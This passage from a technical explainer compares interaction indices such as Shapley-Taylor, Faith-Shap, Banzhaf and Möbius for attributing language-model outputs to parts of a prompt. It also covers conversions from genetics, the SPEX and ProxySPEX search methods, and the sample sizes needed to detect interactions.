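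No pair in the test has any effect without the third feature, but every index in the table except the Möbius coefficients gives pairs a positive score. The two interaction indices do this because they average over backgrounds, including those where the third feature is present. The efficient indices' scores must also add up to the full prompt's output of 1 without a score for the triple.

The second reason disappears if the explanation may include triples. At order 3, the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values all assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that these three indices equal the Möbius coefficients whenever the order of explanation is at least the size of the largest interaction present. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices don't depend on the order, so they still assign 1/2 to each pair.

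Tsai and colleagues collect results that express the indices in a common form. Suppose the experimenter keeps each feature outside the pair independently with probability q, and let c(q) be the pair's average contrast at that keep rate. When pairs are the largest groups an index scores, it gives the pair an average of c(q) over some range of keep rates. For three features that work only together, c(q) = q, the chance that C is present. For four, c(q) = q².

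| Index | Weight on keep rate q | Pair's score, three features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | all at q = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − q) | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Shapley interaction, n-Shapley values | equal for all q | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 6q(1 − q) | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| Banzhaf interaction, Faith-Banzhaf | all at q = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chaining | 2q | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Co-Möbius | all at q = 1 | 1 | 1 |

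The last two rows are less common indices included in *shapiq*, a software package for computing interactions (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024). The chaining index reverses Shapley-Taylor's weighting, giving more weight to fuller prompts than to emptier ones. The co-Möbius transform measures the contrast when all other parts of the prompt are present.

So a pair that has no effect by itself can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on which prompts the index counts most. An index that mostly uses prompts with most features removed measures what the features do nearly alone, while one that mostly uses prompts with most features kept measures what they do in prompts closer to the one the user sent.

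An example from Tsai and colleagues shows that the weights can reverse the sign of a pair's index. Eleven people are available for a task that needs at least two. Once two or more are working, each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair subtracts 0.1 because they get in each other's way. The contrast between two people is −0.1 for 502 of the 512 possible sets of other people present. It is 1.9 when nobody else is there, because neither can start alone, and −1.1 when exactly one other person is there. The Shapley-Taylor index for a pair is +0.1, the Shapley interaction index is 0, Faith-Shap is −0.09 and the Banzhaf index is −0.11.

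The indices disagree mostly because they give different weights to the background with nobody else in it. Shapley-Taylor gives it 18% of the weight, the Shapley interaction index 10%, Faith-Shap 4.5% and Banzhaf 0.2%. The Möbius coefficients are even harder to interpret because they alternate in sign as groups grow, reaching −11 for the whole team. This happens only because one person alone produces nothing.

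A prompt can easily behave the same way. If retrieved documents affect a model's output only when the prompt contains at least two of them, an index that gives heavy weight to nearly empty prompts will indicate synergy between documents that mostly repeat one another.

### A dictionary between the fields

Geneticists and game theorists have often worked out the same quantity under different names.

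| Background for the contrast | Genetics | Game theory |
|---|---|---|
| No other feature | reference-based coefficient, from the wild type | Möbius coefficient, or Harsanyi dividend |
| Every other feature | reference-based coefficient, from the full mutant, up to sign | co-Möbius transform |
| All backgrounds equally | background-averaged coefficient × 2^\|S\| | Banzhaf interaction index |
| Backgrounds weighted by how common they are | Fisher's statistical epistasis, if variants occur independently | weighted Banzhaf interaction index |
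| Every background size equally | no standard counterpart | Shapley interaction index |

Epidemiologists use the first row when they compare everyone with people who have none of the exposures. RERI is the Möbius coefficient in that row divided by the baseline risk. Epidemiologists' average attributable fractions belong to the last row, but only for single causes.

The factor of 2^|S| only changes the scale. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan already include it in their coefficients, so their averaged epistasis equals the Banzhaf interaction index.

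Every index follows from either set of coefficients. Starting from the Möbius coefficients, each index adds up g(U) over the sets U that contain S, with a weight that depends on how much larger U is:

- Shapley interaction: 1/(|U| − |S| + 1)
- Banzhaf interaction: 1/2^(|U| − |S|)
- Shapley-Taylor, for the largest groups: 1/(|U| choose k), an equal split among all subsets of size k

As *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) points out, the Banzhaf weight is a product with one factor of a half for each extra feature, and the Shapley weight can't be broken up like that. This is why each Banzhaf index corresponds to one Fourier coefficient, while a Shapley index needs several. With f(S) for the background-averaged, or Fourier, coefficient, the conversions are

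- Banzhaf interaction: 2^|S| f(S)
- Shapley interaction: 2^|S| Σ f(U)/(|U| − |S| + 1), over sets U that contain S and have 0, 2, 4 or any other even number of extra features
- Möbius: 2^|S| Σ (−1)^(|U| − |S|) f(U), over every set U that contains S
- Faith-Banzhaf of order ℓ: the Möbius formula again, but without any set U larger than ℓ

In the test, all eight Fourier coefficients are 1/8. The Banzhaf index of a pair is therefore 4/8 = 1/2, and the Shapley value of a single feature is 2 × (1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3, as before. Kang and colleagues list the same conversions for SPEX, as does *ProxySPEX* (2025), which describes a successor. Both code a feature as −1 when it is present, so 2^|S| becomes (−2)^|S| in their formulas.

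An experimenter who has the important coefficients can therefore calculate any index without running the model again. Publishing the coefficients is better than publishing one index, because readers can convert the coefficients into any index but cannot recover the triple in the test from a list of pair scores.

### Whether the axioms settle the choice

Shapley's four axioms determine a unique rule for single features but not for groups. In the test, symmetry requires one score s for all the single features and one score p for all the pairs, and efficiency at order 2 requires 3s + 3p = 1. The dummy axiom adds no constraint because every feature matters, and linearity only extends the choice of scores to other value functions. Any s and p that sum to 1/3 therefore satisfy all four axioms. Shapley-Taylor gives s = 0 and Faith-Shap gives s = −1/6, but s = 1/3 with p = 0 is also allowed.

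Each index therefore needs a further requirement, and each gives something up. All six in the table keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

| Index | Further requirement | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | the recursive rule, starting from Shapley values | summing to the output |
| Banzhaf interaction | the recursive rule, starting from Banzhaf values | summing to the output |
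| Shapley-Taylor | no large interaction may affect the scores of groups below the top order | the recursive rule; best fit |
| n-Shapley values | agreement with the Shapley interaction index at the top order | the recursive rule for smaller groups |
| Faith-Shap | best fit under Shapley's weights | the recursive rule; keeping large interactions out of small groups |
| Faith-Banzhaf | best fit with equal weights | summing exactly to the output |

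Tsai and colleagues call the recursive rule and the Shapley-Taylor requirement less natural than the original axioms, and say that they themselves require only a faithful approximation. The recursive rule seems natural enough, though, since it extends the idea that an interaction is the difference between two effects of A. Faithfulness is also an extra requirement, and it doesn't determine a single index. Tsai and colleagues prove that if every prompt gets a finite weight, the best-fit indices that satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom still form a family with two free parameters.

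Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, call Faith-Shap "the principled choice when explanation fidelity matters". Whether it is depends on which prompts the explanation has to be faithful to. With ten features, and leaving out the empty and full prompts, Faith-Shap puts 39% of its weight on prompts that keep or remove exactly one feature. Faith-Banzhaf puts 2% there and most of the rest on prompts that keep about half the features. Muschalik and colleagues mention a recent result that the n-Shapley values of order 2 are also a best fit, under slightly different weights from Faith-Shap's.

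If we merge two features into one, the Banzhaf value of the merged feature is the sum of the two original values. Merging A and B in the test gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The Shapley value of the merged feature is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values sum to 2/3. Splitting a sentence into two clauses can therefore increase its total Shapley value without changing the prompt. Both indices still depend on how we divide the text, since merging A and B also raises the value of C, from 1/3 to 1/2 under Shapley and from 1/4 to 1/2 under Banzhaf.

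The axioms are useful for ruling out an index that lacks a needed property, but which property is needed depends on the task.

### Matching the index to the task

An efficient index is safer for summarizing one output, because a reader will probably add up the scores. Among efficient indices, Shapley-Taylor's single-feature scores are the easiest to read, because each is the effect of adding that feature to the bare prompt. Faith-Shap's score of −1/6 may lead a reader to think that A lowers the output, which it never does.

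Negative scores can also be informative. Tsai and colleagues explained the judgments of BERT, an older language model, on film reviews. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, while the pair had a score of 0.818. The negative scores reflect the model's actual behavior here, because each word makes its judgment more negative unless the other is present.

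To predict the output under new masks, we need a best-fit index whose weights match the distribution of those masks. If all eight versions of the test prompt are equally likely, Faith-Banzhaf limited to pairs explains 86% of the variance, Faith-Shap 81% and Shapley-Taylor 62%. If the masks keep 90% of features, the weights should favour nearly full prompts. A weighted version of the Banzhaf index allows this, and *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) applies it to models that score how well a caption matches an image. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices shouldn't be used for prediction unless they are converted first. For the full test prompt, whose output is 1, adding up the unconverted values predicts 5/2 with the Shapley index and 9/4 with the Banzhaf index.

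Someone looking for a specific group should use an index of the same order as the group's size, because pairwise scores can't identify a larger group. A model with three real pairwise interactions and no triple would get exactly the same Faith-Shap scores as the model in the test, 1/2 per pair and −1/6 per feature. The group's Möbius coefficient measures its interaction in an otherwise empty prompt, and the Banzhaf index measures its average interaction, with less noise. If only the interaction in the prompt the user sent matters, the co-Möbius coefficient is the right measure.

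Comparing Shapley-Taylor with Faith-Shap at order 2 takes little computation and can reveal interactions among more than two parts of the prompt. The two indices must agree if the model contains no such interactions, so a disagreement larger than the sampling error proves that it contains some. In the test, Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3 and Faith-Shap gives 1/2.

But sampling error can create false interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated functions with a single interaction of known size, using up to a million samples for each value. They recovered a three-way interaction precisely. They reliably detected a seven-way interaction but could not estimate it precisely, and with too few samples, false interactions appeared among smaller groups.

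### Extremes instead of averages

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that it is a mistake to give each pair one signed score. Their main example is a model that reports whether an odd number of its three yes-or-no inputs are "yes". They replace missing inputs with random values, so the expected squared error is 1/2 until the model has all three inputs, and then 0. The reduction in error therefore follows the same pattern as the three-feature test, with values half as large.

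The reported scores for each pair in this example are 0 under Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, and a spurious 1/4 in magnitude under the Shapley interaction index. But the zeros appear only if the explanation includes triples. If it stops at pairs, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give spurious scores, 1/6 and 1/4 respectively.

Their alternative is better justified in other cases. For each feature, they record the gain from adding it first and the smallest and largest gains from adding it on any background. The smallest gain is the feature's unique contribution, the drop from the first gain to the smallest is redundancy, and the rise from the first to the largest is synergy. For pairs, they record the largest positive and largest negative contrasts separately.

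Suppose three instructions each reverse the answer, so that the output is 1 with one or three of them and 0 with none or two. The contrast between two of the instructions is −2 without the third and +2 with it. The Shapley and Banzhaf indices for the pair both average these to 0, which hides the interaction. Reporting both extremes reveals it. Möbius coefficients also reveal it, at −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple, but they don't directly show that the pair's contrast changes sign. However, noise inflates extremes, so the largest of a thousand noisy contrasts will look substantial even when every true contrast is zero.

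### Metagame: how one token changes another's score

All the indices so far are symmetric, in that the score for A and B doesn't distinguish A's influence on B from B's influence on A. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, try to separate the two. They start with any method that scores single tokens. They then treat the score of token i as the output to explain, mask the other tokens, and calculate how much each of them contributes to that score:

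φ(j → i) = the Shapley value of token j in a game whose payoff is the score of token i, with i always present

Token i's individual effect is the score it gets when every other token is absent. This effect and the contributions of all the other tokens add up to i's original score.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that if the original scores are Shapley values, the influences of two parts on each other always sum to the pair's Shapley-Taylor index. They also note that the two influences are equal by design. In the test, A's Shapley value is 1/3 when B and C are both present and 0 otherwise, so B and C each contribute 1/6 to it. B's influence on A is therefore 1/6, as is A's influence on B, and they sum to the pair's Shapley-Taylor index of 1/3.

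Differences between the directions therefore come from other ways of scoring tokens, such as methods that use gradients. Baniecki and colleagues illustrate this with the function x₁ + x₁x₂². When they score each input by multiplying it by its gradient, x₁ influences the score of x₂ twice as much as x₂ influences the score of x₁, because of the square. But if both features can only be present (1) or absent (0), x₂² equals x₂, so no masking experiment could detect the difference. The direction depends on the scoring method and on how the network responds to partial inputs, so we shouldn't interpret it as one word acting on another.

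Baniecki and colleagues applied their method to the open language model Gemma 3 using AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network's layers to score each token. They averaged the scores over up to 100 tokens of each response. For a question about a vegan recipe, AttnLRP alone ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest. The new scores also highlighted the pairs "is" and "vegan", and "honey" and "butter". In a prompt about a medical scan, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but the presence of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". A symmetric index would merge these opposite effects into one number.

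The evidence for language models is limited. Baniecki and colleagues measured how often the method found word pairs that people had labelled as interacting, using a small set of prompts with two to four such pairs each. They describe this as a qualitative showcase and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests such as deleting pairs of tokens. The labels also show which words belong together in English, and the model may use different combinations.

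Their tests on image-caption models are stronger. They joined four labelled pictures into a grid and measured how much of the interaction score linked each word to the right picture, where chance is 25%. With all four objects in the caption, one version of their method scored 90% on CLIP, and the weighted Banzhaf index scored 79%. However, an interaction between a word and its picture is easier to test than one between two words in a long prompt, because the right answer is known in advance.

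## Finding interactions in long prompts

An experimenter can calculate any interaction index from the outputs for every masked version of a prompt, but a long prompt has too many versions to run them all. A prompt with n features has 2ⁿ masked versions, which is about a million for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Even listing the possible groups of features soon becomes unmanageable, because the number of groups with up to d features grows roughly as nᵈ. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five.

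Faster arithmetic helps only with short prompts. Kim and Lee sped up the exact calculation of Faith-Shap scores by up to 280 times. The weights in the Faith-Shap formula depend only on the sizes of the groups involved, so their program goes through the features one at a time and keeps two running counts. It scored all groups of up to three among 20 features in 8 seconds, while the exact mode of the *shapiq* package ran out of memory at 16 features. But the program first needs the model's outputs for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features, which limits it to about 25 features. Kim and Lee tested it on tables of data and small models, where outputs take little time to compute. At one second per run, collecting the outputs from a language model would take 12 days for 20 features and more than a year for 25.

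With longer prompts, the experimenter has to run a small sample of masks and infer the outputs for the rest. That works only if the interactions follow some pattern.

### Three assumptions

SPEX assumes that few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a handful of features (low order). Its successor, ProxySPEX, also assumes hierarchy, meaning that when a group of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too.

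Several studies support the assumption that interactions are sparse. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3 to 5% of interactions reproduced, with little error, a model's output on every masked version of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sampled 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset and also found that a small set of strong interactions dominated. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the same pattern. However, the first two studies counted AND and OR terms, while SPEX requires sparse Fourier coefficients. Sparsity in AND and OR terms doesn't establish sparsity in Fourier coefficients, because a ten-way AND is a single AND term but has 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients.

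As evidence that interactions are low order, Kang and colleagues report that the groups they found usually had fewer than five features. That finding depends partly on the masks. If each feature has an even chance of staying in the prompt, all ten features of a ten-way AND are present in only one mask out of 1,024 on average. A search can miss that AND and still predict the outputs of random masks very well, even though the user's original prompt contains all ten features.

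The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 samples of film reviews and captioned images. For each sample, *ProxySPEX* listed the groups of features with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each group and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. It was more than 80% of the time. That figure would be weak evidence by itself, because a single feature passes the test whenever the mean (the coefficient of the empty group) is on the list. A list with the mean, 79 single features and 20 pairs of other features would score 80% without any hierarchy. A second measure rules this out, because nearly all the groups could be built up from the empty group one feature at a time, in some order, without leaving the list.

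We should also expect hierarchy from ANDs and ORs, since the AND of features A and B has equal Fourier coefficients for A, B and the pair. The exception is when two instructions each reverse the answer, because then only the pair has a nonzero coefficient.

### How SPEX identifies a group

For example, suppose a prompt has three features, A, B and C. The mean log-odds of an answer is 1, and the only other nonzero Fourier coefficient is 2, for the pair A and B. The log-odds are then 3 when A and B are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one of them is present.

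Instead of all eight masks, the experimenter runs four: all three features, A alone, B alone and C alone. In these four, C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent. The signs used to calculate C's coefficient are therefore the same as the signs for the pair, and the experimenter can calculate only the sum of the two coefficients:

(3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2

Statisticians call this aliasing. The 2 could come from C or from the pair. To find out which, the experimenter repeats the four runs with one feature flipped, so that it is present where it was absent and vice versa. Flipping a feature reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group contains it.

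| | Features kept in the four runs | Outputs | Sum for C and the pair A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original masks | ABC; A; B; C | 3; −1; −1; 3 | 2 |
| A flipped | BC; none; AB; AC | −1; 3; 3; −1 | −2 |
| B flipped | AC; AB; none; BC | −1; 3; 3; −1 | −2 |
| C flipped | AB; AC; BC; none | 3; −1; −1; 3 | 2 |

The sign changes for A and B but not for C, so the coefficient belongs to the pair A and B. Here the method takes 16 runs, more than the eight needed to run every mask, but it saves runs on long prompts.

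SPEX sets up eight imaginary switches and connects each feature to a random selection of them. Whether a feature stays in the prompt depends on whether an even or odd number of its switches are on. The eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, which give 256 masks, and every Fourier coefficient falls into one of 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

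Flipping one feature at a time would take another 100 sets of 256 runs for a prompt with 100 features. SPEX uses fewer runs by flipping many features at once. Each sign then shows only whether the group contains an odd or an even number of the flipped features. Kang and colleagues choose which features to flip using a BCH code, an error-correcting code designed to repair garbled digital messages. With 100 features, 40 patterns of flips are enough to identify any group of up to five features.

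The code also allows for some wrong signs, which can occur because the small coefficients in a sum act as noise. In the basic version, the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong signs cannot exceed five. SPEX can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if all 40 signs are right. A refinement does somewhat better by treating signs as doubtful when the sum is close to zero.

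Sometimes two large coefficients fall into the same sum. If 100 of them spread at random over 256 sums, about 32% will share a sum with another. SPEX does the procedure three times, with a different set of connections each time, so only about 3% will share a sum in all three. When it identifies a coefficient in one set, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the other two. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more. For 100 features, this takes 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 runs, where the 41 is the original masks plus the 40 patterns of flips.

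Kang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar search for Möbius coefficients. It failed in practice because those coefficients amplify noise, for the same reason that subtracting from the wild type does in genetics. SPEX finds the Fourier coefficients and then converts them.

### How much of the output SPEX explains

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and 200 reading questions. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the questions. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting, sorting or adding up facts in a passage. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the reviews. The table gives the faithfulness (R²) of each method on 10,000 new random masks per example. The middle column gives the score of the best index that lists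 every group of features up to some size, where that was feasible.

| Text | Additive fit | All groups listed | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
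| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | | 0.67 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | | 0.55 |

The short DROP passages are far from additive. Very little of the missing 71% can be error, because the team read the probabilities directly and estimated at most 63 single effects from more than 20,000 runs. Nearly all of it is interaction on this scale. SPEX recovers less than half of that interaction, which suggests that the sparsity assumption fits this task less well than film reviews.

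SPEX's advantage is also small for the longest texts. On reviews of more than 1,024 words, it found an average of only 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. But its R² was 0.71, so it may have missed many more, and the low count is weak evidence that few interactions exist.

Kang and colleagues also checked the groups against the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering the HotpotQA questions. SPEX matched those sentences better than third-order indices did, and with fewer runs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations don't group the sentences, while SPEX returns interactions. The score was the share of each group's sentences that people had marked, so a single marked sentence counted as fully correct, and a high score doesn't show that SPEX combined the right sentences.

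Changing the prompt is a better test. Llama-3.2-3B answered the altered trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, in which pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched", and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason not to pull the lever, which should make the right answer easier.

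SPEX may not be necessary for moderately long prompts. Kang and colleagues point out that an experimenter can list all the Fourier coefficients up to a low order and fit them with the LASSO, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. For 100 features and their pairs, there are 5,051 coefficients, including the mean. They found that this method usually predicts better than fitting Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf scores.

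### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* replaces the designed masks with random ones that keep each feature half the time, then fits boosted decision trees to the outputs. A decision tree splits the runs by whether one feature is present, splits each part by another feature, and so on. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of small trees, fitting each to the errors the earlier trees left.

The next step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. At each split, it takes the average of the two sides and half the difference between them. For the two-feature AND, the tree splits on A and then, where A is present, on B. The split on B has outputs of 0 and 1, which give an average of 1/2 and a coefficient of 1/2 for B. Where A is absent, the output and all coefficients are 0. Averaging the two sides of the split on A gives the AND's coefficients for the mean and B, both 1/4, and half the difference gives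 those for A and the pair, also 1/4.

ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set, for reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. ProxySPEX can then re-estimate these coefficients by regression on the original runs, and it keeps the new estimates only if they predict held-out runs better.

Hierarchy matters for the trees because each split is chosen by how much it immediately improves the prediction. Trees therefore easily find an interaction if one of its features also has an average effect. Two instructions that each reverse the answer have no average effect, so splitting on either one doesn't immediately improve the prediction. Boosted trees did poorly in a simulation with ten groups of five features and no effects from smaller groups.

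The paper reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features, somewhat fewer than the 31,488 at the setting Kang and colleagues used, and that ProxySPEX is equally faithful with about a tenth as many. For a 3,000-token prompt, 2,000 runs still means processing 6 million tokens to explain one answer. The tests covered 20 reviews, 50 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP, and 50 captioned images. With 2 to 8 times n log₂ n runs, where n is the number of features (1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 features), ProxySPEX was on average 15 to 25% more faithful than an additive fit. With so few runs, SPEX often did no better than the additive fit.

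The models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026: DistilBERT, the image-caption model CLIP, and Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters (the main text and the appendix name different ones). The trolley experiments added GPT-4o mini, from 2024. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, published in November 2026, still describes SPEX as tested on only a handful of datasets. A stronger model might combine more sentences at once, or rely less on accidental word combinations, so the 200 coefficients and the gains in faithfulness may not hold for current models.

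*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates the indices directly from the trees instead of through Fourier coefficients and remains fast when the trees are deep. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the datasets were tables, and the model being explained was often itself a set of boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for language and image models.

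ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors by estimating the interactions in those errors and adding them to the trees' estimates. For Shapley interactions among n features, the team's bound on the variance of this correction grows as log n for single features, n for pairs and n² for triples. With many features, the correction can therefore add more error than it removes, and the team recommends it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

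### Why interactions need more runs

Suppose an experimenter runs N random masks that each keep any given feature with probability one half, and everything other than the features of interest gives the output a standard deviation of σ. The average effect of feature A compares one half of the runs with the other, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction contrast for features A and B compares four groups of N/4 runs, so its standard error is 4σ/√N. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes four times as many runs, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as many. A three-way contrast has a standard error of 8σ/√N, so a three-way interaction takes four times as many runs to detect as a two-way interaction of the same size.

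If the model in the invented example returns only text, detecting A's average effect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 41 runs of each of the four prompts. Detecting the interaction with the same probability takes about 300 runs of each.

Sampling answers can add far more noise than the other features do. Suppose a model's probability of giving the answer averages 0.3 over random masks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between runs is 0.01 if the experimenter can read the probability, but 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if the experimenter sees only whether the answer appeared. The same precision then takes 21 times as many runs, so an experiment that needed 2,000 runs would need 42,000.

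Sampled answers are a particular problem for SPEX because it relies on signs. Suppose A and B from the invented example are part of a long prompt, and the answer still appears in about 10% of runs. The pair's Fourier coefficient is 0.023. Each sum averages 256 sampled answers, which gives it a standard error of about 0.019. Roughly 4 of the 40 signs will therefore be wrong, but the basic decoding allows only 3 wrong signs for a pair.

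Lauziere and colleagues suggest running the same prompt with several seeds, which makes sense if the experimenter cares about that particular prompt. For estimating average effects over random masks, a new mask for each run is better, because it averages over the other features as well as the sampling noise, while repeating a mask reduces only the sampling noise.

### The cost of testing many groups

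A search also has to allow for chance findings. If an experimenter tests all 4,950 pairs of 100 features at the 5% level, about 250 will look significant even if none interact. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The last column of the table shows how many times more data a test then needs to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

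| Search | Tests | Significance level | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| All pairs of 100 prompt features | 4,950 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 |
| All triples of 100 prompt features | 161,700 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 |
| All pairs of 500,000 genetic variants | 125 billion | 4.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.4 |

The amount of extra data needed grows slowly, even for a whole genome. But geneticists already need many people to detect small interactions, and they can't create more people with a rare combination of variants. Laboratory geneticists can create every combination, but only for about a dozen mutations. A prompt experimenter can choose the combinations and run as many as the budget allows. Random masks also keep the features independent, whereas neighbouring variants in a genome tend to be inherited together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

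Lauziere and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in their arithmetic experiment. Their procedure starts with single prompt components, then considers pairs, triples and groups of four. It enforces the hierarchy assumption by adding a group only if its smaller subsets are already in the regression model. The group's p-value must also be below the corrected threshold. Adding the selected interactions raised the adjusted R² from 0.72 to 0.86 for Mistral-7B, but only from 0.76 to 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B.

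The gain was small probably partly because the search covered only interactions among the ten worked sums, not those between sums and instructions. In GPT-OSS-20B, the instruction "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered the score by 3.06 from a fitted baseline of 3.32. With the score already close to zero, a wrong sum can hardly lower it further, so the instruction probably interacts with many of the sums.

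The p-values in this experiment also don't have their usual meaning, because the team had a complete set of exact probabilities with no sampling error. The regression treats any interactions it leaves out as noise. Here the correction only sets a cutoff for coefficient size, and the experimenter could have ranked the exact coefficients instead. The selected models were hardly sparse, with 19 and 21 of the 45 possible pairs. Methods that depend on sparsity may not suit short prompts made of closely related parts.

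### Testing whether a feature interacts with anything

Geneticists can avoid testing every pair by asking first whether a variant interacts with anything at all. *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies* introduced a test for this called MAPIT. *Leveraging the genetic correlation between traits improves the detection of epistasis* writes out the model for variant j:

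y = μ + xⱼβⱼ + Σ xₗβₗ + Σ xⱼxₗαₗ + ε, with both sums over all the other variants l

Here y is the trait, μ is a constant, each x is the number of copies of a variant, each β is a single effect, each α is an interaction with variant j, and ε is noise. MAPIT tests whether the variance of the α terms is above zero instead of estimating each term. This takes one test per variant rather than one per pair, so 100 prompt features would need 100 tests instead of 4,950. The test doesn't identify which variants interact with j, and it may miss a single weak interaction when most of the α terms are zero.

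A faster successor, FAME, made the test practical for very large studies. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* applied it to 53 traits in about 300,000 people and found 16 significant signals across 12 traits. The study tested only variants already known to affect the trait by themselves so, like ProxySPEX, it would miss a variant whose effects cancel out on average.

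*Investigating the sources of variable impact of pathogenic variants* used FAME to test a narrower question, whether the rest of the genome changes the effect of carrying a particular disease variant. It notes that estimates covering all pairs at once have large standard errors and low power. The corresponding question for a prompt is whether the effect of one instruction, such as a safety rule, depends on the rest of the text.

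A prompt experimenter can test whether a feature interacts with anything more directly than a geneticist can, by running the same random mask with and without the feature. The difference between the two results is the feature's effect on that background, meaning the rest of the prompt as masked. If the model gives token probabilities and the runs are repeatable, any variation in this effect between backgrounds proves an interaction on the chosen scale. In the invented example, two pairs of runs are enough. The comparison covers interactions of every order and doesn't assume hierarchy. An instruction that raises the probability on half the backgrounds and lowers it on the other half can have an average effect of zero, but its effect clearly varies.

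For 100 features, testing 50 random masks and then retesting each one with a single feature flipped, for every feature in turn, takes 5,050 runs, about as many as ProxySPEX uses at its upper setting. If only 12 features have effects that vary, the experimenter can leave the other 88 in the prompt and run all 4,096 combinations of the 12, which gives every interaction among them exactly. Fifty masks that keep half the features would still miss an effect that requires ten features together, so the experimenter should also try some masks that remove only a few. If the model returns only text, each difference is −1, 0 or 1 and can vary by chance alone, so a variance test like MAPIT becomes useful again.

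## What masking experiments cannot determine

A search over a long prompt of n words tests only a few thousand of the 2ⁿ possible masks, and those runs don't determine what the model would do on the rest. Even with all 2ⁿ outputs, an experimenter has to choose which terms to describe them with and what counts as removing a word. The outputs also don't determine how the model produces them.

### Masks that nobody ran

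Suppose a prompt has three features, A, B and C, and the experimenter runs seven of its eight versions, leaving out the one that keeps only A and B. The probability of the answer is 1 for the full prompt and 0 for the other six. If t is the missing probability, the Möbius coefficient is t for the pair A and B, 1 − t for the triple and 0 for everything else. Any t from 0 to 1 is consistent with the seven runs. At t = 1 the answer requires only A and B, and at t = 0 it requires all three features.

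Assuming sparsity is not enough to determine t, because the result depends on which coefficients are counted. Both extremes have a single nonzero Möbius coefficient, so counting those does not distinguish them. There are four nonzero Fourier coefficients at t = 1 and eight at t = 0, so minimising their number would give t = 1, making C irrelevant. Running the missing prompt would determine t directly.

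With 100 features and 2,000 masks, there are about 10³⁰ coefficients and only 2,000 equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. If the sparse set accurately predicts the model's output under new random masks, that is good evidence for it, but only for masks of the same kind. If each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, the chance that any of the 2,000 masks keeps 75 or more features is below one in a thousand. An effect that appears only when at least 75 features are present would therefore almost certainly change neither the fit nor the test results.

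### One OR or three ANDs

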